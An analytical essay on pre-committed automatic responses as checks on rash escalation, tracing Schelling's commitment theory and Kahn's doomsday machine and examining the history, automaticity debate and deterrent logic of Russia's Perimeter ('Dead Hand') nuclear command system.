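# Pre-committed automatic responses as safeguards against rash action by leaders and AI developers

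## What a pre-committed automatic response is, and why leaders might be bound by one

A pre-committed automatic response is an action that an institution chooses in advance and that follows when stated conditions are met, without a new decision by the person in charge. Governments have written such responses into laws and built them into nuclear forces, and stock exchanges use them to halt trading. AI developers have promised them as if-then commitments, under which stated safeguards or a halt will follow if a model shows a stated dangerous capability. Their designers usually distrust the decision that someone would otherwise make later, in a hurry and with poor information. The gravest such decisions involve unilateral escalation, meaning a dangerous step that one leader or developer can take alone, such as launching a missile or releasing a hazardous AI system.

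The economist Thomas Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, illustrated the arrangement with a house sale. A buyer values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay only $16,000. The seller knows this and can hold out for more. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Buying at $17,000 would now leave him $2,000 worse off instead of $3,000 better off. Any price above $16,000 is worse for him than walking away, because he would gain less than $4,000 from the purchase and lose $5,000 on the bet. The seller can see this and accepts $16,000.

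The bet has four parts. The trigger is the buyer paying more than $16,000. The judge determines whether that has happened. Here the judge is whoever enforces the bet, but in other arrangements it is a sensor. The default action, which follows unless somebody intervenes, is the payment of $5,000. The override is the power to stop, delay or cancel the response. The third party holds it because he can release the buyer.

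Schelling saw that the override, the third party's power to release the buyer from the bet, was the weak point. The seller can offer the third party a modest sum for the release and threaten to sell at $16,000 otherwise. The third party would collect nothing from that sale, so he does better to take the money, and the bet has only moved the haggling to him. To make the bet hold, the buyer needs a third party whom the seller cannot easily reach, a large number of them, or an institution that depends on its reputation for never renegotiating.

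### Binding others and binding oneself

The buyer limits his own choices in order to influence the seller. Nuclear deterrence needs a similar commitment because the threat to retaliate is hard to believe. Kenny (2021), in *The Logic of Deterrence*, argues that a country which has suffered a nuclear attack would not serve even its own interest by striking back. An enemy who reasons the same way may expect the victim to hesitate. Schelling (1966), in *The Art of Commitment*, thought it would be hard to keep the Soviets from expecting the Americans to reconsider and give them what his children called "one more chance".

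An automatic response leaves no time for deliberation, and leaders have sometimes claimed to have one. In 1959 Nikita Khrushchev told the American diplomat Averell Harriman that if the United States sent tanks into Berlin, Soviet rockets would "fly automatically", and his colleagues repeated "automatically" in chorus. In October 1962 President Kennedy announced that the United States would treat any nuclear missile launched from Cuba against any country in the western hemisphere as a Soviet attack requiring full retaliation. Schelling thought this was inconsistent with Kennedy's own policy of proportionate response, yet he believed the announcement alone made full-scale war after a single explosion somewhat more likely. Some French commentators went further and proposed a law to put France's nuclear force beyond civilian control.

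Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force, took the idea to its extreme. In *Herman Kahn’s Doomsday Machine*, a magazine reprint of pages from his 1960 book *On Thermonuclear War*, Kahn (2014) supposes that engineers could build a device able to kill everyone on Earth for about $10 billion. They bury it thousands of feet underground and connect it to a computer that receives signals from hundreds of sensors across the United States. The computer sets off the device if five nuclear bombs explode on American soil. If the code had no errors, this would seem the ideal deterrent against a direct attack, because retaliation would not depend on anyone being willing to order it.

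Kahn then rejected the machine. Deterrence can fail, and a failure of this machine "kills too many people and kills them too automatically", with no chance for anyone to intervene. Even if decision-makers could control it reliably, he doubted that Western governments would spend billions to give a few individuals such power over the world. One side also could not use the machine to impose rules on the other, because the Soviets would rush to build their own, and each side's first rule would presumably forbid the other to have one. A milder arrangement, in which a nuclear attack automatically leads both countries to destroy each other with their weapons, seemed dangerous to him because some people had stopped finding it bizarre.

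A Hudson Institute summary of Kahn's book lists six properties he wanted in a deterrent: frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, not prone to accidents, and controllable. The doomsday machine is as inexorable as a weapon can be because its builders gave up control of it. Anyone who sets up an automatic response likewise gives up some control to make the response harder to stop.

A commitment meant to influence other people must also be visible to them. Schelling called such a commitment a needless surrender of flexibility if the other party does not know of it. The plot of the film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964) depends on such a secret commitment. Daniel Ellsberg, a former colleague of Kahn's, recalls in an extract published by WTTW News that the Soviet leader installs a doomsday machine before revealing it to the world, and that one bomb from an American B-52 sent by a rogue commander sets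 it off.

A much older use of precommitment is to bind oneself against one's own later conduct. In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song draws sailors to their deaths. He has his crew tie him to the mast, stops their ears with wax and orders them to keep him there however much he begs. The social theorist Jon Elster based a theory of precommitment on this story. In the definition that Verbeek (2007) attributes to him, a person commits herself if she acts now in a way that leaves her with only some of the options she would otherwise have had later. Tying Ulysses to the mast fits this definition exactly. Schelling's bet fits it loosely, since the buyer can still pay $17,000 if he is willing to accept the loss. On the traditional view, which Elster (2003) discusses in *Don't burn your bridge before you come to it*, people make a commitment while calm to prevent a decision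 they would otherwise make in the heat of passion.

It is unclear how often politicians bind themselves. Spinoza claimed that kings usually instruct their judges to ignore unlawful royal commands. *Ulysses Unbound* (Elster, 2000) reports the opposite view from the Norwegian historian Jens Arup Seip, who held that people in politics never try to bind themselves, only others. Elster thinks Seip overstated this, but he now agrees more with Seip than with those who see constitutions mainly as a way for their makers to bind themselves. He points out that Ulysses also constrained his rowers, by putting wax in their ears. A government that entrenches a rule shortly before an election may well be trying to bind its successor.

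Someone also has to enforce the commitment. In *Ulysses Unbound*, an essay that shares its title with Elster's book, Pelc (2026) asks how the shipmates know whether to trust the Ulysses who ordered them to tie him up or the one who begs to be released. The crew can tell fairly easily, because Ulysses told them about the song in advance. A president who tries to cancel an automatic response may have lost his nerve, or he may have learned something that its designers never foresaw, and his staff may have no way to tell which.

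### Three ways to restrain a leader

An institution that wants to stop its leader from escalating can block the act, guarantee a penalty for it, or remove the reason to hurry.

The rope and a lock that opens only with a second person's key both block action. Blocking works on a leader in any state of mind, whether furious, drunk or misinformed, but it does the most harm when the leader is right and has to act at once.

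A penalty leaves leaders free to act but makes acting worse for them. Kahn's machine would have restrained Khrushchev in this way. The penalty has to exceed the gain, as the $5,000 exceeded the $4,000, and the leader has to be sure it will follow and be able to weigh it against the gain. Schelling compared some threats to trying to persuade a new puppy that you will beat it if it wets the floor. The threat cannot work if the puppy cannot hear, understand or control itself. Penalties therefore suit a calculating leader, such as one planning a deliberate attack, but work poorly on a panicking one, and panic is a large part of the reason for wanting restraints.

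The case for removing the reason to hurry comes from Schelling (1960), who argued in *Meteors, Mischief, and War* that wars result from decisions rather than accidents. A false alarm or a stray bomb leads to war only if somebody believes that he will lose by waiting. If his weapons will survive a first blow, he can wait for better evidence. Keeping bombers on constant patrol may therefore make accidental war less likely, even if they crash more often than bombers on the ground, because with part of the force safely in the air nobody has to act at once on an ambiguous signal.

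The enemy also benefits, because he has less reason to fear a panicky attack and so less reason to strike early. Without such reassurance, each side's fear can increase the other's. Schelling's *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958) examines whether small probabilities of attack could grow into large ones as two rational players each allow for what the other fears.

### Why nuclear leaders have reason to hurry

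A land-based missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and a missile from a submarine near the coast can arrive in half that time or less. In that time a government has to detect the launch, check that it is real, reach the leader and get an order. In *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, an essay first published in 1960, Schelling (2005) complained that new weapons had "inhumanly compressed the time available to make the most terrible decisions". He thought the two sides shared an interest in undoing this and could pursue it without trusting each other.

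A country that fears losing its missiles in an attack can adopt launch on warning, a plan to fire them when sensors report an attack, before any warhead has landed. Schelling described the choice facing a force that can react within fifteen minutes: firing may start a war over a false alarm, but waiting may leave it with nothing to fire if the alarm is real. The leader may also be too indecisive, or too wise, to act as fast as a computer. A government can spend money on better warning or on forces that depend less on warning, such as missiles in hardened silos, on mobile launchers or in submarines. Schelling thought forces that can survive without warning provide double security, because they let both sides wait.

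Preparations for rapid action can also become hard to stop. In 1914, railways and army reserves combined into a mobilization that was both hard and dangerous to stop once it had begun, according to a passage from Schelling's *Arms and Influence* quoted in Isegoria's blog post *The worst military confrontation* (2026).

Missiles that survive an attack are useless if nobody can order their launch. A decapitation strike is an attack meant to kill the leadership or cut it off before it can order retaliation. In *The Doomsday Machine Summary*, which introduces his book on American nuclear planning, Ellsberg states that thousands of weapons are on hair-trigger alert, aimed mainly at Russian military targets, including command and control. A leader who expects to die in the first minutes has another reason to fire early, even if the missiles are secure.

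One answer is predelegation, in which the leader gives subordinates authority in advance to use weapons under stated conditions, for example if contact with the capital ends. British prime ministers leave sealed instructions aboard Britain's missile submarines in case the government at home no longer exists. Such measures take pressure off the leader, but predelegation also increases the number of people who can start a nuclear war, and its advocates have not always wanted calm. Schelling thought that proposals to give American theatre commanders nuclear authority in peacetime were partly meant to replace civilian hesitancy with military boldness, or at least to make it look that way to the enemy.

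### Fail-safe and fail-deadly

A common trigger is the loss of an expected signal, and designers have to choose what happens when the signal stops. A familiar example is a train driver's dead man's switch. The driver keeps a pedal or handle pressed down, and if he faints and lets go, the brakes come on. The train is fail-safe because it stops when control ends. If his foot merely slips, the false trigger delays the train by a few minutes.

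A retaliation system can use nearly the same mechanism with the opposite default. A command post might send out a signal at regular intervals, with missiles set to launch if the signal stops and sensors also detect nuclear explosions. This system is fail-deadly, meaning that a loss of contact can trigger a strike. If a cable broke and a sensor malfunctioned at the same time, the system could launch by mistake and kill millions of people.

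A fail-deadly system can both deter an enemy and calm its owner. The enemy gains nothing from killing the leadership if retaliation will follow anyway. The leader no longer has to decide within ten minutes to ensure retaliation, so he can wait to see whether a doubtful alarm is real. Some people who worked on Perimeter (which Western writers call Dead Hand), the Soviet backup system for transmitting a launch order, say it was meant to calm Soviet leaders in this way.

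The system deters an enemy only if the enemy knows about it, but even a secret system can make the leader more willing to wait, provided he trusts it. It removes one reason to launch early, but he can still do so out of anger or because he wants to strike first for some other reason.

### What to ask of any such arrangement

Whether an arrangement restrains anybody depends on who sets the trigger, who judges whether it has been met, and who can stop the response. A leader who can redefine "attack" or "dangerous capability" on the day has bound himself to very little. If nobody can stop the response, it will go ahead even when the signal was wrong, as it would in Kahn's machine. If the leader can stop it, he is restrained only for as long as he wants to be. If somebody else can, that person may give way to money or pressure, like the third party to the house buyer's bet.

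How automatic a response can sensibly be depends on the harm a false trigger would do, so a railway that can tolerate many needless stops can automate more than a nuclear state that cannot tolerate one needless launch. It is difficult to establish whether a deterrent held when tested, because an attack that never comes has many possible explanations. Better evidence comes from cases where a sensor was wrong, or where a leader tried to get out of an arrangement that had become inconvenient.

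## Perimeter: what the Soviet Union built

The Soviet Union put Perimeter, its backup system for transmitting a nuclear launch order, on combat duty in January 1985, and Russia still operates it. Officials have confirmed little more than that. In *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems*, a survey of Russian nuclear command and control, Ryabikhin (2019) notes that the Defence Ministry's website says the system was introduced in 1986. Sergei Karakayev, the commander of the Strategic Rocket Forces, told a newspaper in 2011 that it existed and was on duty, Ryabikhin adds. He regards its capabilities as unknown and most published descriptions as rumour. The better accounts rely on one Communist Party memorandum, the recollections of people who worked on Soviet nuclear forces, and the inferences of outside analysts, who have often relied on the same few witnesses.

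### The fear of a decapitation strike

In 1972 the Soviet leadership attended a briefing on a hypothetical war with the United States, in which an American attack killed 80 million Soviet citizens and destroyed 85 percent of the country's industrial capacity. When someone asked Leonid Brezhnev, the party leader, to push a button, he trembled and asked his defence minister whether this was "definitely an exercise". The story comes from a Soviet general who was there. BDM Corporation, a Pentagon contractor, included it in a 1995 study of Soviet intentions that drew on interviews with former Soviet officers and officials. Burr and Savranskaya (2009) published the study in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*.

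Almost everyone BDM interviewed on the Soviet side had believed that the United States was preparing a first strike. During the 1960s, Defence Minister Andrei Grechko and other commanders thought it would be nearly impossible to retaliate after a surprise attack, so they wanted to be able to strike first if they saw one coming. Later in the decade, the political leaders demanded a real ability to retaliate. This required stronger missile silos, better early warning and better ways to send orders, including the command rocket, a missile that carried a radio transmitter instead of a warhead.

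Soviet procedure, however, let very few people order a launch. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a book by Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, reconstructs it from a handful of open sources. Only the supreme commander, the country's leader, could issue the preliminary command, which connected the links of the command system and made it ready to carry a launch order. He could order the launch only after the early-warning system had produced a "missile attack" signal. Before a Soviet first strike there would be no such signal, so staff at the central command post would have had to generate one by hand, on the orders of the supreme commander and the defence minister. According to the chapter, this let the military prevent a leader from deciding alone on a first strike. This restraint on unilateral escalation did not depend on Perimeter.

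The same centralisation left the country open to a decapitation strike, because nobody else was entitled to fire the surviving missiles. *Could a machine give Russia’s nuclear launch order?* (Khodorkovsky, 2026) cites the nonproliferation expert Jeffrey Lewis as saying that the leaders of such a hierarchical state have always feared that everything beneath them would collapse without them.

Soviet planners responded with reserve command posts, some in aircraft or under mountains. They wrote rules under which those posts could order a launch if the leader had disappeared, and they added extra channels for sending the order. Perimeter, strictly speaking, is one of those channels. Podvig (2026), in *Is the Dead Hand back?*, uses "Dead Hand" for the general approach and "Perimeter" for the communication system built around the command rockets. Many journalists use either name for the whole system,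 which partly explains the long argument over whether Perimeter is automatic.

### The test of November 1984

Development began in 1974, and test flights of the first command rocket, a converted intercontinental missile, started in 1979. On 13 November 1984 American intelligence tracked two Soviet long-range missiles launched 40 minutes apart in what looked like a routine test. Nine years later Bruce Blair, a nuclear specialist at the Brookings Institution, revealed in the *New York Times* that the Soviets had been rehearsing a secret system for retaliating after the death of their leaders. *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993) drew on interviews with Russians who had designed and operated the system, and American officials corroborated key details.

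In Blair's account, the General Staff, the top military body, started the exercise from a simulated war room in Leningrad and sent a "fail deadly" message to a special radio station in the Moscow military district. The message contained part of the unlock codes that the General Staff holds to prevent unauthorized launches by lower ranks, and this part allowed the station to act on its own. The station then sent a launch order to a command rocket at the Kapustin Yar test site. The rocket flew to within radio range of missile bases in Kazakhstan and relayed the order. An SS-18, one of the heaviest Soviet missiles, then left its silo and flew to a test area on the Kamchatka peninsula.

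The two launches are the best-supported part of this account because American sensors recorded them. The three types of command rocket Blair mentions, which he calls by their Western names SS-17, SS-20 and SS-25, also match the Russian missiles that Khodorkovsky and others list as the basis for successive generations of command rocket. The messages between the war room, the radio station and the rocket are known only from testimony. Blair also does not specify whether anyone at the radio station had to approve the order that day, so the exercise is better evidence of how an order would reach the missiles than of who would give it.

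### From the leader's order to the launch

Podvig, Blair and Valery Yarynich, a Soviet colonel who had worked on nuclear command and control, describe much the same sequence for a real war:

1. The leadership switches the system on. Podvig identifies this step with the preliminary command, which the supreme commander would normally issue once early warning had reported incoming missiles. He could also issue it earlier in a crisis. The command launches nothing, but without it the later steps cannot happen.

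2. Sensors look for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. Former officials mentioned detectors for light, seismic shock, radiation and air pressure.

3. Equipment at the command post checks whether it can still reach the leadership and the General Staff. By Yarynich's account, if the link survived and somewhere between 15 minutes and an hour passed without further signs of attack, the system would shut down, on the assumption that somebody was still alive to decide.

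4. If the sensors have registered explosions and the link is dead, authority passes to the duty officers in a protected bunker. They can then order a launch with their own authorising codes.

5. On their order the command rockets take off and broadcast the launch order and codes over the missile fields for 20 to 50 minutes. Missiles in surviving silos fire without any action by their crews. Later versions could also reach mobile missile units, submarines and bombers.

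The trigger requires the leader's advance permission, detected explosions and lost contact. A broken cable would not be enough, and neither would a single explosion while Moscow could still be reached. The leader can stop the process by never switching the system on, or by staying alive and in contact. Once he is dead or out of contact, the officers in the bunker can stop it by declining to give the order.

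Perimeter delegated launch authority in advance, subject to electronic checks. Blair pointed out that the United States had done something similar with less technology. From the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s, American commanders had authority to order retaliation if they lost contact with the national leadership and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil.

Some of these details are less certain than they look in a numbered list. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* uses "apparently" when describing the explosion sensors and "probably" when describing the moment the leader gives permission. According to its notes, there is almost no information about the Russian command system, and the main sources include a book by Blair and writings by Yarynich, so agreement among Blair, Yarynich and Podvig does not amount to three independent confirmations.

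### How automatic was it?

Nobody seriously disputes that a command rocket could launch a silo missile without its crew. The debate is about whether a person in the bunker has to approve the launch order, or whether a circuit can issue it once the sensors all indicate an attack.

Blair's 1993 article described a nearly automatic system that would form the launch order itself after detecting explosions and a break in communications. A small team had to be present for "certain mechanical procedures", but the rest was "totally automated". According to Khodorkovsky, Blair's source was Yarynich, who later corrected him, saying that the command rockets and the missiles worked without people but officers in a protected command post still made the final decision. Yarynich's piece in the *New York Times* was titled "The Doomsday Machine's Safety Catch". Blair had also spoken to other Russians, but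 Yarynich's correction deserves more weight because he had direct experience and Blair had relied on him. By 2007 Blair was calling the system semi-automatic.

The BDM interviews contradict one another. Colonel General Andrian Danilevich, who had advised the chief of the General Staff on doctrine, said the Soviets had explored systems in which sensors would launch the command rockets directly, but had "considered them too dangerous and unreliable" and stopped. Burr and Savranskaya report that several others said the military had deployed an automatic trigger, to be activated only in a crisis. This group included Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Strategic Rocket Forces, and Vitaly Katayev, a former arms adviser in the party's Central Committee, who thought the system had been "definitely operational" by the early 1980s. Viktor Surikov, who had been deputy director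 of a missile research institute, said engineers had designed the automatic system but Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev had rejected it on the advice of Korobushin, one of the men who said it had been deployed.

It is hard to tell from their testimony alone which of these men is right. They were speaking in the early 1990s about secret work from a decade or more earlier, and BDM's own analysts warned that time distorts memories and that people recall selectively. Some of the men may also have been describing different things. An officer who says that sensors "trigger" a launch could mean that the sensors fire the rockets, or that they turn on a light that signals someone else to fire them.

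In 1985 Oleg Belyakov, head of the Central Committee's department for military industry, wrote an internal paper on how to make the strategic forces more effective. Podvig's website, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, published a translated extract in 2006. Belyakov complained that a proposal for "a fully automated retaliatory strike system", which the top command would activate in a crisis, had not received adequate attention. He added in brackets "with a notification to the adversary".

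Belyakov is unlikely to have complained that a system was being neglected if it was already on duty, so his memorandum is good evidence that the Soviet Union had no fully automatic system in operation in 1985, the year Perimeter entered service. It also counts against Katayev's recollection, if he meant a system that needed no human decision in the bunker, because the two men had worked in the same department. It is not evidence about what anyone built afterwards. The words in brackets suggest that Belyakov understood Schelling's point that a commitment influences only those who know of it. The Soviet government, however, kept Perimeter secret.

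*The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* describes an automatic variant of Perimeter that designers also considered before deployment. The supreme commander could activate the system at the first signs of an attack, and the command rockets would launch automatically unless the command station received an order to stop within a certain time. A leader who received a doubtful warning could activate the system, then cancel the launch if the warning turned out to be false. If a warhead killed him first, retaliation would still follow.

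The variant guaranteed retaliation by launching if the leader was silent. This was dangerous because he might be alive and certain that the alarm was false, yet unable to get a message through. According to the chapter, those who decided on deployment considered the risk that nobody could stop the sequence once it was running, and they dropped the variant. "By all indications" the Soviet Union never deployed it. In the version that entered service, somebody else makes the decision if the leader is silent.

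Podvig has argued for years that Perimeter is a backup communication channel and that its rockets launch only on a human order. In the 2006 discussion on his website he wrote that Perimeter "did not and does not have" an automatic response. He thought Blair had mixed up different aspects of the problem, since the ability to launch a missile without a crew has little or nothing to do with an automatic decision to retaliate. His position on the technology had shifted somewhat by 2026, when he accepted that the system's logic could in principle allow it to work without further human input after the preliminary command, and wrote that this capability already existed in the 1980s. Part of the difference is that he meant the command rockets in 2006 and the wider command system in 2026. Even so, the evidence supports "had but did not use" rather than the stronger claim "did not have". The Belyakov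 memorandum shows that the military was not operating an automatic system, but it cannot show that the equipment was incapable of it.

### Object 1335 and the investigation of 2026

The argument returned to the news in September 2026 because of Kosvinsky Kamen, a mountain in the northern Urals near the village of Kytlym. Beneath it is a command bunker that the Russian military calls Object 1335. The War Zone's *Putin Reveals Existence Of New Nuclear Command Bunker* reports that parts of it lie under roughly 1,000 feet of granite.

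The bunker's early dates come from a poster on the history of the military unit that runs it. The Dossier Center, a Russian investigative group, found the poster, and Podvig published a translation. Between 1975 and 1980 planners proposed a command post with "absolute" protection and showed that deeply buried antennas could work. In 1981 surveyors found that radio waves passed unusually well through the mountain's rock. Construction of the bunker, planned as a reserve central command post for the Strategic Rocket Forces, began in 1982, three years before Perimeter went on duty. The radio station in Blair's account of the 1984 test was near Moscow. In a later article, which a reader quoted on the website Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, Blair wrote that the Moscow stations had become vulnerable and that Kosvinsky restored Russia's confidence in its ability to retaliate.

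On 26 September 2026 the Danish outlet Danwatch, working with the *Sunday Times* and the Dossier Center, reported a large expansion of the site. Danwatch's *Military documents reveal how Russia has reactivated a top-secret doomsday system* (2026) draws on more than two million Russian military procurement records, which its reporters copied from a public database. From 2018 the Defence Ministry placed thousands of orders for Object 1335. LB.ua's *Медіа* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the findings, lists at least 22,000 tonnes of steel, more than 56,500 tonnes of cement, about 600 kilometres of electric cable and 182 ventilation units. The records include references to at least 24 underground chambers, and the main exit is about 2.5 kilometres from the emergency exits. In 2019 the ministry also bought cooling equipment with a capacity of about 5 megawatts, which the journalists think may serve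 communications and computing equipment that runs around the clock. Satellite pictures show large earthworks around the entrances.

The bunker's construction is well documented, but its purpose is less so, because purchase orders for building materials do not show how it will be used. The link to Perimeter rests mainly on articles by retired officers. The Insider, an independent Russian outlet, reports that Major General Viktor Khalin wrote in 2022 of work at Object 1335 to place Perimeter's automation system on experimental combat duty. In 2025 a Colonel Andreyev wrote that the facility had gone on full combat duty in 2023. President Putin may have referred to it in 2020, when he told officials that an "absolutely secure facility" for controlling the nuclear forces was nearly finished, according to a transcript quoted in LBC's *Russia plotting nuclear domesday bunker underneath remote mountain*.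 The quoted words do not name the place, and he could also have meant a similar bunker at Yamantau, another mountain, which *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* describes.

Danwatch called this the reactivation of a doomsday system, since analysts had long believed that the bunker was dormant. Podvig replied on 30 September that Russia could not reactivate something it had never switched off. He thinks the poster leaves no doubt that the bunker has been operating for years. He accepts that the recent work is a significant upgrade but finds nothing to suggest that it changed the principles of Russian nuclear command. Nor does he read it as paranoia, since any nuclear power needs a command system that can survive an attack. Other evidence also suggests that the system was upgraded rather than reactivated. Karakayev said in 2011 that Perimeter was on duty, and in December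 2019 Deputy Defence Minister Alexei Krivoruchko mentioned plans for a new mobile command rocket, Sirena-M, in an interview that the Bulgarian article *Денят на Страшния съд* cites.

It is also unclear whether Moscow wanted the West to notice. The Czech report *Objekt 1335. Rusové obnovili bunkr soudného dne*, from iDNES.cz, cites experts who believe the ministry published its tenders as a signal. That would be a late version of Belyakov's notification to the adversary. But Danwatch says that the Russian authorities repeatedly tried to restrict access to the database, and that its reporters needed complex scripts and servers in three countries to copy the records. If Moscow had wanted the tenders to be noticed, it would probably have made them easier to access.

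Khalin, who helped develop the original Perimeter and worked on its modernisation between 2005 and 2010, wrote in a veterans' newspaper that Russia could now retaliate in both "automated" and "automatic" mode. In automated mode a person makes the final decision, while in automatic mode the sequence runs to the end by itself once the leadership has selected that mode and the conditions are met. In 2026 he wrote again of a "technical capability" for an automatic retaliatory strike.

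Khalin is a better witness than most because he worked on the equipment, but he also has a reason to make his work sound impressive. Even if the system has an automatic mode, as he claims, he gives no sign that any leader has ever selected it or planned to.

Podvig doubts that the choice of mode matters much at this point in the chain. An officer deep inside a mountain sees a red light, which means that all the conditions are met, and turns a key. Podvig asks whether the result would be very different if a wire ran from the light to the lock instead. Khodorkovsky thinks the difference is enormous, because a person can hesitate, question the information and check it again. Podvig's own article gives some support for this view. It describes an occasion when the Rocket Forces' command centre sent out a preliminary command by mistake, and only one missile division raised its readiness while the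 others recognised the error.

Those divisions, however, had good reason to suspect a mistake, since nothing else suggested a war. An officer in the bunker would act only after his instruments had registered nuclear explosions and contact with Moscow had been lost, and by then he would have few ways to check and little reason to wait. Podvig worries more about an earlier stage, when people assess early-warning data and the leader decides whether to issue the preliminary command. Much of that work is already automated, and removing the last people from it would be more dangerous than automating the officer's role in the Urals bunker. Nobody, including Khalin, claims that Russia has removed them.

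## Did Perimeter restrain Soviet leaders?

Perimeter may have helped at the stage that worries Podvig most, when a leader has to act on early-warning data. The journalist Nicholas Thompson argued this in 2009, in an article for *Wired* and then in an NPR interview published by KPBS (2009). He said that Soviet radars might mistake a flock of geese for an American strike, and that a leader who had Perimeter could wait to find out. Thompson said the system "was built to deter the Soviet Union", and he thought it had made the world safer.

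ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* reports that Thompson had spoken at length with Yarynich, the colonel who corrected Blair. But the idea is older than Thompson's article. *False Alarms, True Dangers?*, Barrett's 2016 RAND paper on how Russia and the United States could stumble into nuclear war, cites both Thompson and a 1995 book by Blair for it. Blair had also relied on Yarynich, so Thompson and Blair may not be independent sources.

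In Barrett's version, which differs slightly from Thompson's, the system was meant to make Russian generals confident enough of retaliation to accept it instead of a pre-emptive attack or launch on warning. Only the leader could permit a launch, but he would have heard his generals' advice when deciding, so calming them could matter as much as calming him.

### Why a leader might wait

Suppose a warning arrives, and the leader must either launch at once or wait to see whether warheads land. Let p be the chance that the attack is real and s the chance that retaliation will still happen if he waits. R is the value he places on retaliating, and C is how bad he thinks it would be to launch at a country that has not attacked.

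If the attack is real, launching at once secures R, while waiting secures only sR on average. Haste therefore gains him (1 − s)R, with probability p. If the alarm is false, haste costs him C, with probability 1 − p. Launching at once looks better only if

p(1 − s)R > (1 − p)C

which gives a threshold of

p* = C / (C + (1 − s)R).

He should wait unless he thinks the chance of a real attack is above p*. Suppose, purely for illustration, that C equals R and he has only a 0.1 chance of retaliating after a wait. The threshold is then about 0.53, so he launches on a warning he thinks is slightly more likely to be true than false. If Perimeter raises his chance of retaliating to 0.9, the threshold rises to about 0.91.

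Perimeter makes a difference mainly to a leader who already fears an attack, because how far p rises after a warning depends on what he expected beforehand. Suppose such a warning is 50 times as likely when an attack is under way as when it is not. A leader who had put the chance of an attack at 1 in 1,000 would raise it to about 5 percent, and he would wait with or without Perimeter. In a crisis he might have started at 1 in 10, and the same warning would raise his estimate to about 85 percent. He would then launch if s were 0.1 and wait if it were 0.9.

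Perimeter also matters only to a leader who wants revenge. If he agrees with Kenny that striking back would serve no purpose, R is zero and he has no reason to hurry. For a leader who values retaliation ten times as much as he dreads a mistaken war, Perimeter raises the threshold from 0.10 to 0.50. That is a large improvement, but he would still launch on any warning he thought more likely true than false.

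The formula leaves out another reason to fire early, which is to destroy enemy missiles before they take off. Viktor Surikov, the missile engineer who said he had designed an automatic trigger for Perimeter, described both motives in a 1993 interview for the BDM study *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995). He said that the basic Soviet posture was pre-emption, primarily because well-informed leaders did not believe that Soviet missiles and communications could survive an attack and respond. This corresponds to a low s in the formula, and it is the best evidence that some Soviet planners reasoned roughly along those lines. But he added that launching at the same time as the Americans was a far less attractive fallback, because the whole American arsenal would then hit the Soviet Union.

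Perimeter could not help with that. If striking first prevents damage worth D, the threshold falls to C / (C + D + (1 − s)R). With C equal to R and D half as large, raising s from 0.1 to 0.9 lifts the threshold only from about 0.42 to 0.63. D shrinks once the enemy's missiles are in the air, because hitting empty silos prevents little damage. War on the Rocks makes the same point about an American reply to a Russian first strike. Perimeter therefore gives a leader a better reason to forgo launch on warning than to forgo pre-emption.

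However reliable Perimeter was, it could calm a leader only if he trusted it. Surikov's account suggests that the best-informed people in Moscow had little faith in Soviet equipment.

### The device's own errors

A backup system can also cause a launch. Suppose, again only for illustration, that the yearly chance of a rash launch is 1 in 1,000 without Perimeter and 1 in 5,000 with it. The system then prevents, on average, 8 rash launches in 10,000 years, and it is worth having only if it causes fewer than 8 mistaken ones in that time. Engineers cannot test a machine for that long, so they have to estimate the rate of mistaken launches from the failure rates of the machine's parts.

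According to Barrett's analysis, Perimeter would launch by mistake only if, during a crisis, something resembled a nuclear explosion near Moscow and the links to the leadership failed at about the same time. Meteoroids illustrate how much protection this combination gives. About eight a year explode with the energy of at least a kiloton of TNT. In October 1990, American satellites registered one over the Pacific as a possible nuclear explosion, and the Defense Department took months to identify it. If these explosions are spread evenly over the globe, one should occur within 50 kilometres of Moscow roughly every 8,000 years. If Perimeter is switched on for one week in every ten years, one should occur there while it is on about once in four million years, and the links would still have to fail at about the same time to cause a launch.

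Unrelated accidents are therefore a minor worry, but the combination gives much less protection when a single event produces both signals. In a hypothetical scenario of Barrett's, terrorists set off a nuclear weapon in Moscow during a crisis with the United States. The sensors detect the blast, which also cuts the bunker's links to headquarters. The officer has felt the explosion, his console shows that every condition is met, and he has about an hour to launch, with no other information. Barrett thinks an attack by a third country, such as China, could be particularly dangerous, because it would probably combine explosions with attacks on communications.

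When the BDM interviewer asked the retired general Varfolomei Korobushin whether an earthquake could trigger Dead Hand, he replied that the system was off outside a crisis. This shortens the time in which an error can happen but concentrates the danger in the weeks when sabotage, overloaded networks and real explosions are most likely. Blair wrote in 1993 that the risk of an accidental launch was impossible to know but clearly rose in a crisis. If leaders switched the system on once a decade, the standard of 8 errors in 10,000 years would permit 8 errors in 1,000 activations. Nobody outside Russia can say whether Perimeter meets even that standard.

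The officer's freedom to refuse reduces these errors, but it also reduces s, since he might refuse after a real attack. A leader who wants revenge to be certain therefore has a reason to prefer the automatic version, which the Soviet command considered too dangerous.

### What the secrecy shows

Guy Raz, the NPR host, found it odd that the Soviets hid a deterrent when the United States had publicised the Strategic Defense Initiative, its missile defence plan known as Star Wars. Thompson gave him three explanations. Soviet officials were so secretive that they had not told even their own arms negotiators about Perimeter. Americans who knew about the system would have had a better chance of disabling or tricking it. Finally, the system was meant mainly to influence the Soviet Union's own leaders.

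The last explanation is coherent, because a secret system can still reassure its owner, and may reassure him more if the enemy has made no plans to attack it. But the first two explanations are enough to account for the secrecy. The Soviet government would have had reason to conceal Perimeter whether it was meant to restrain anybody or only to guarantee revenge, so the secrecy is consistent with Thompson's claim but adds little support to it.

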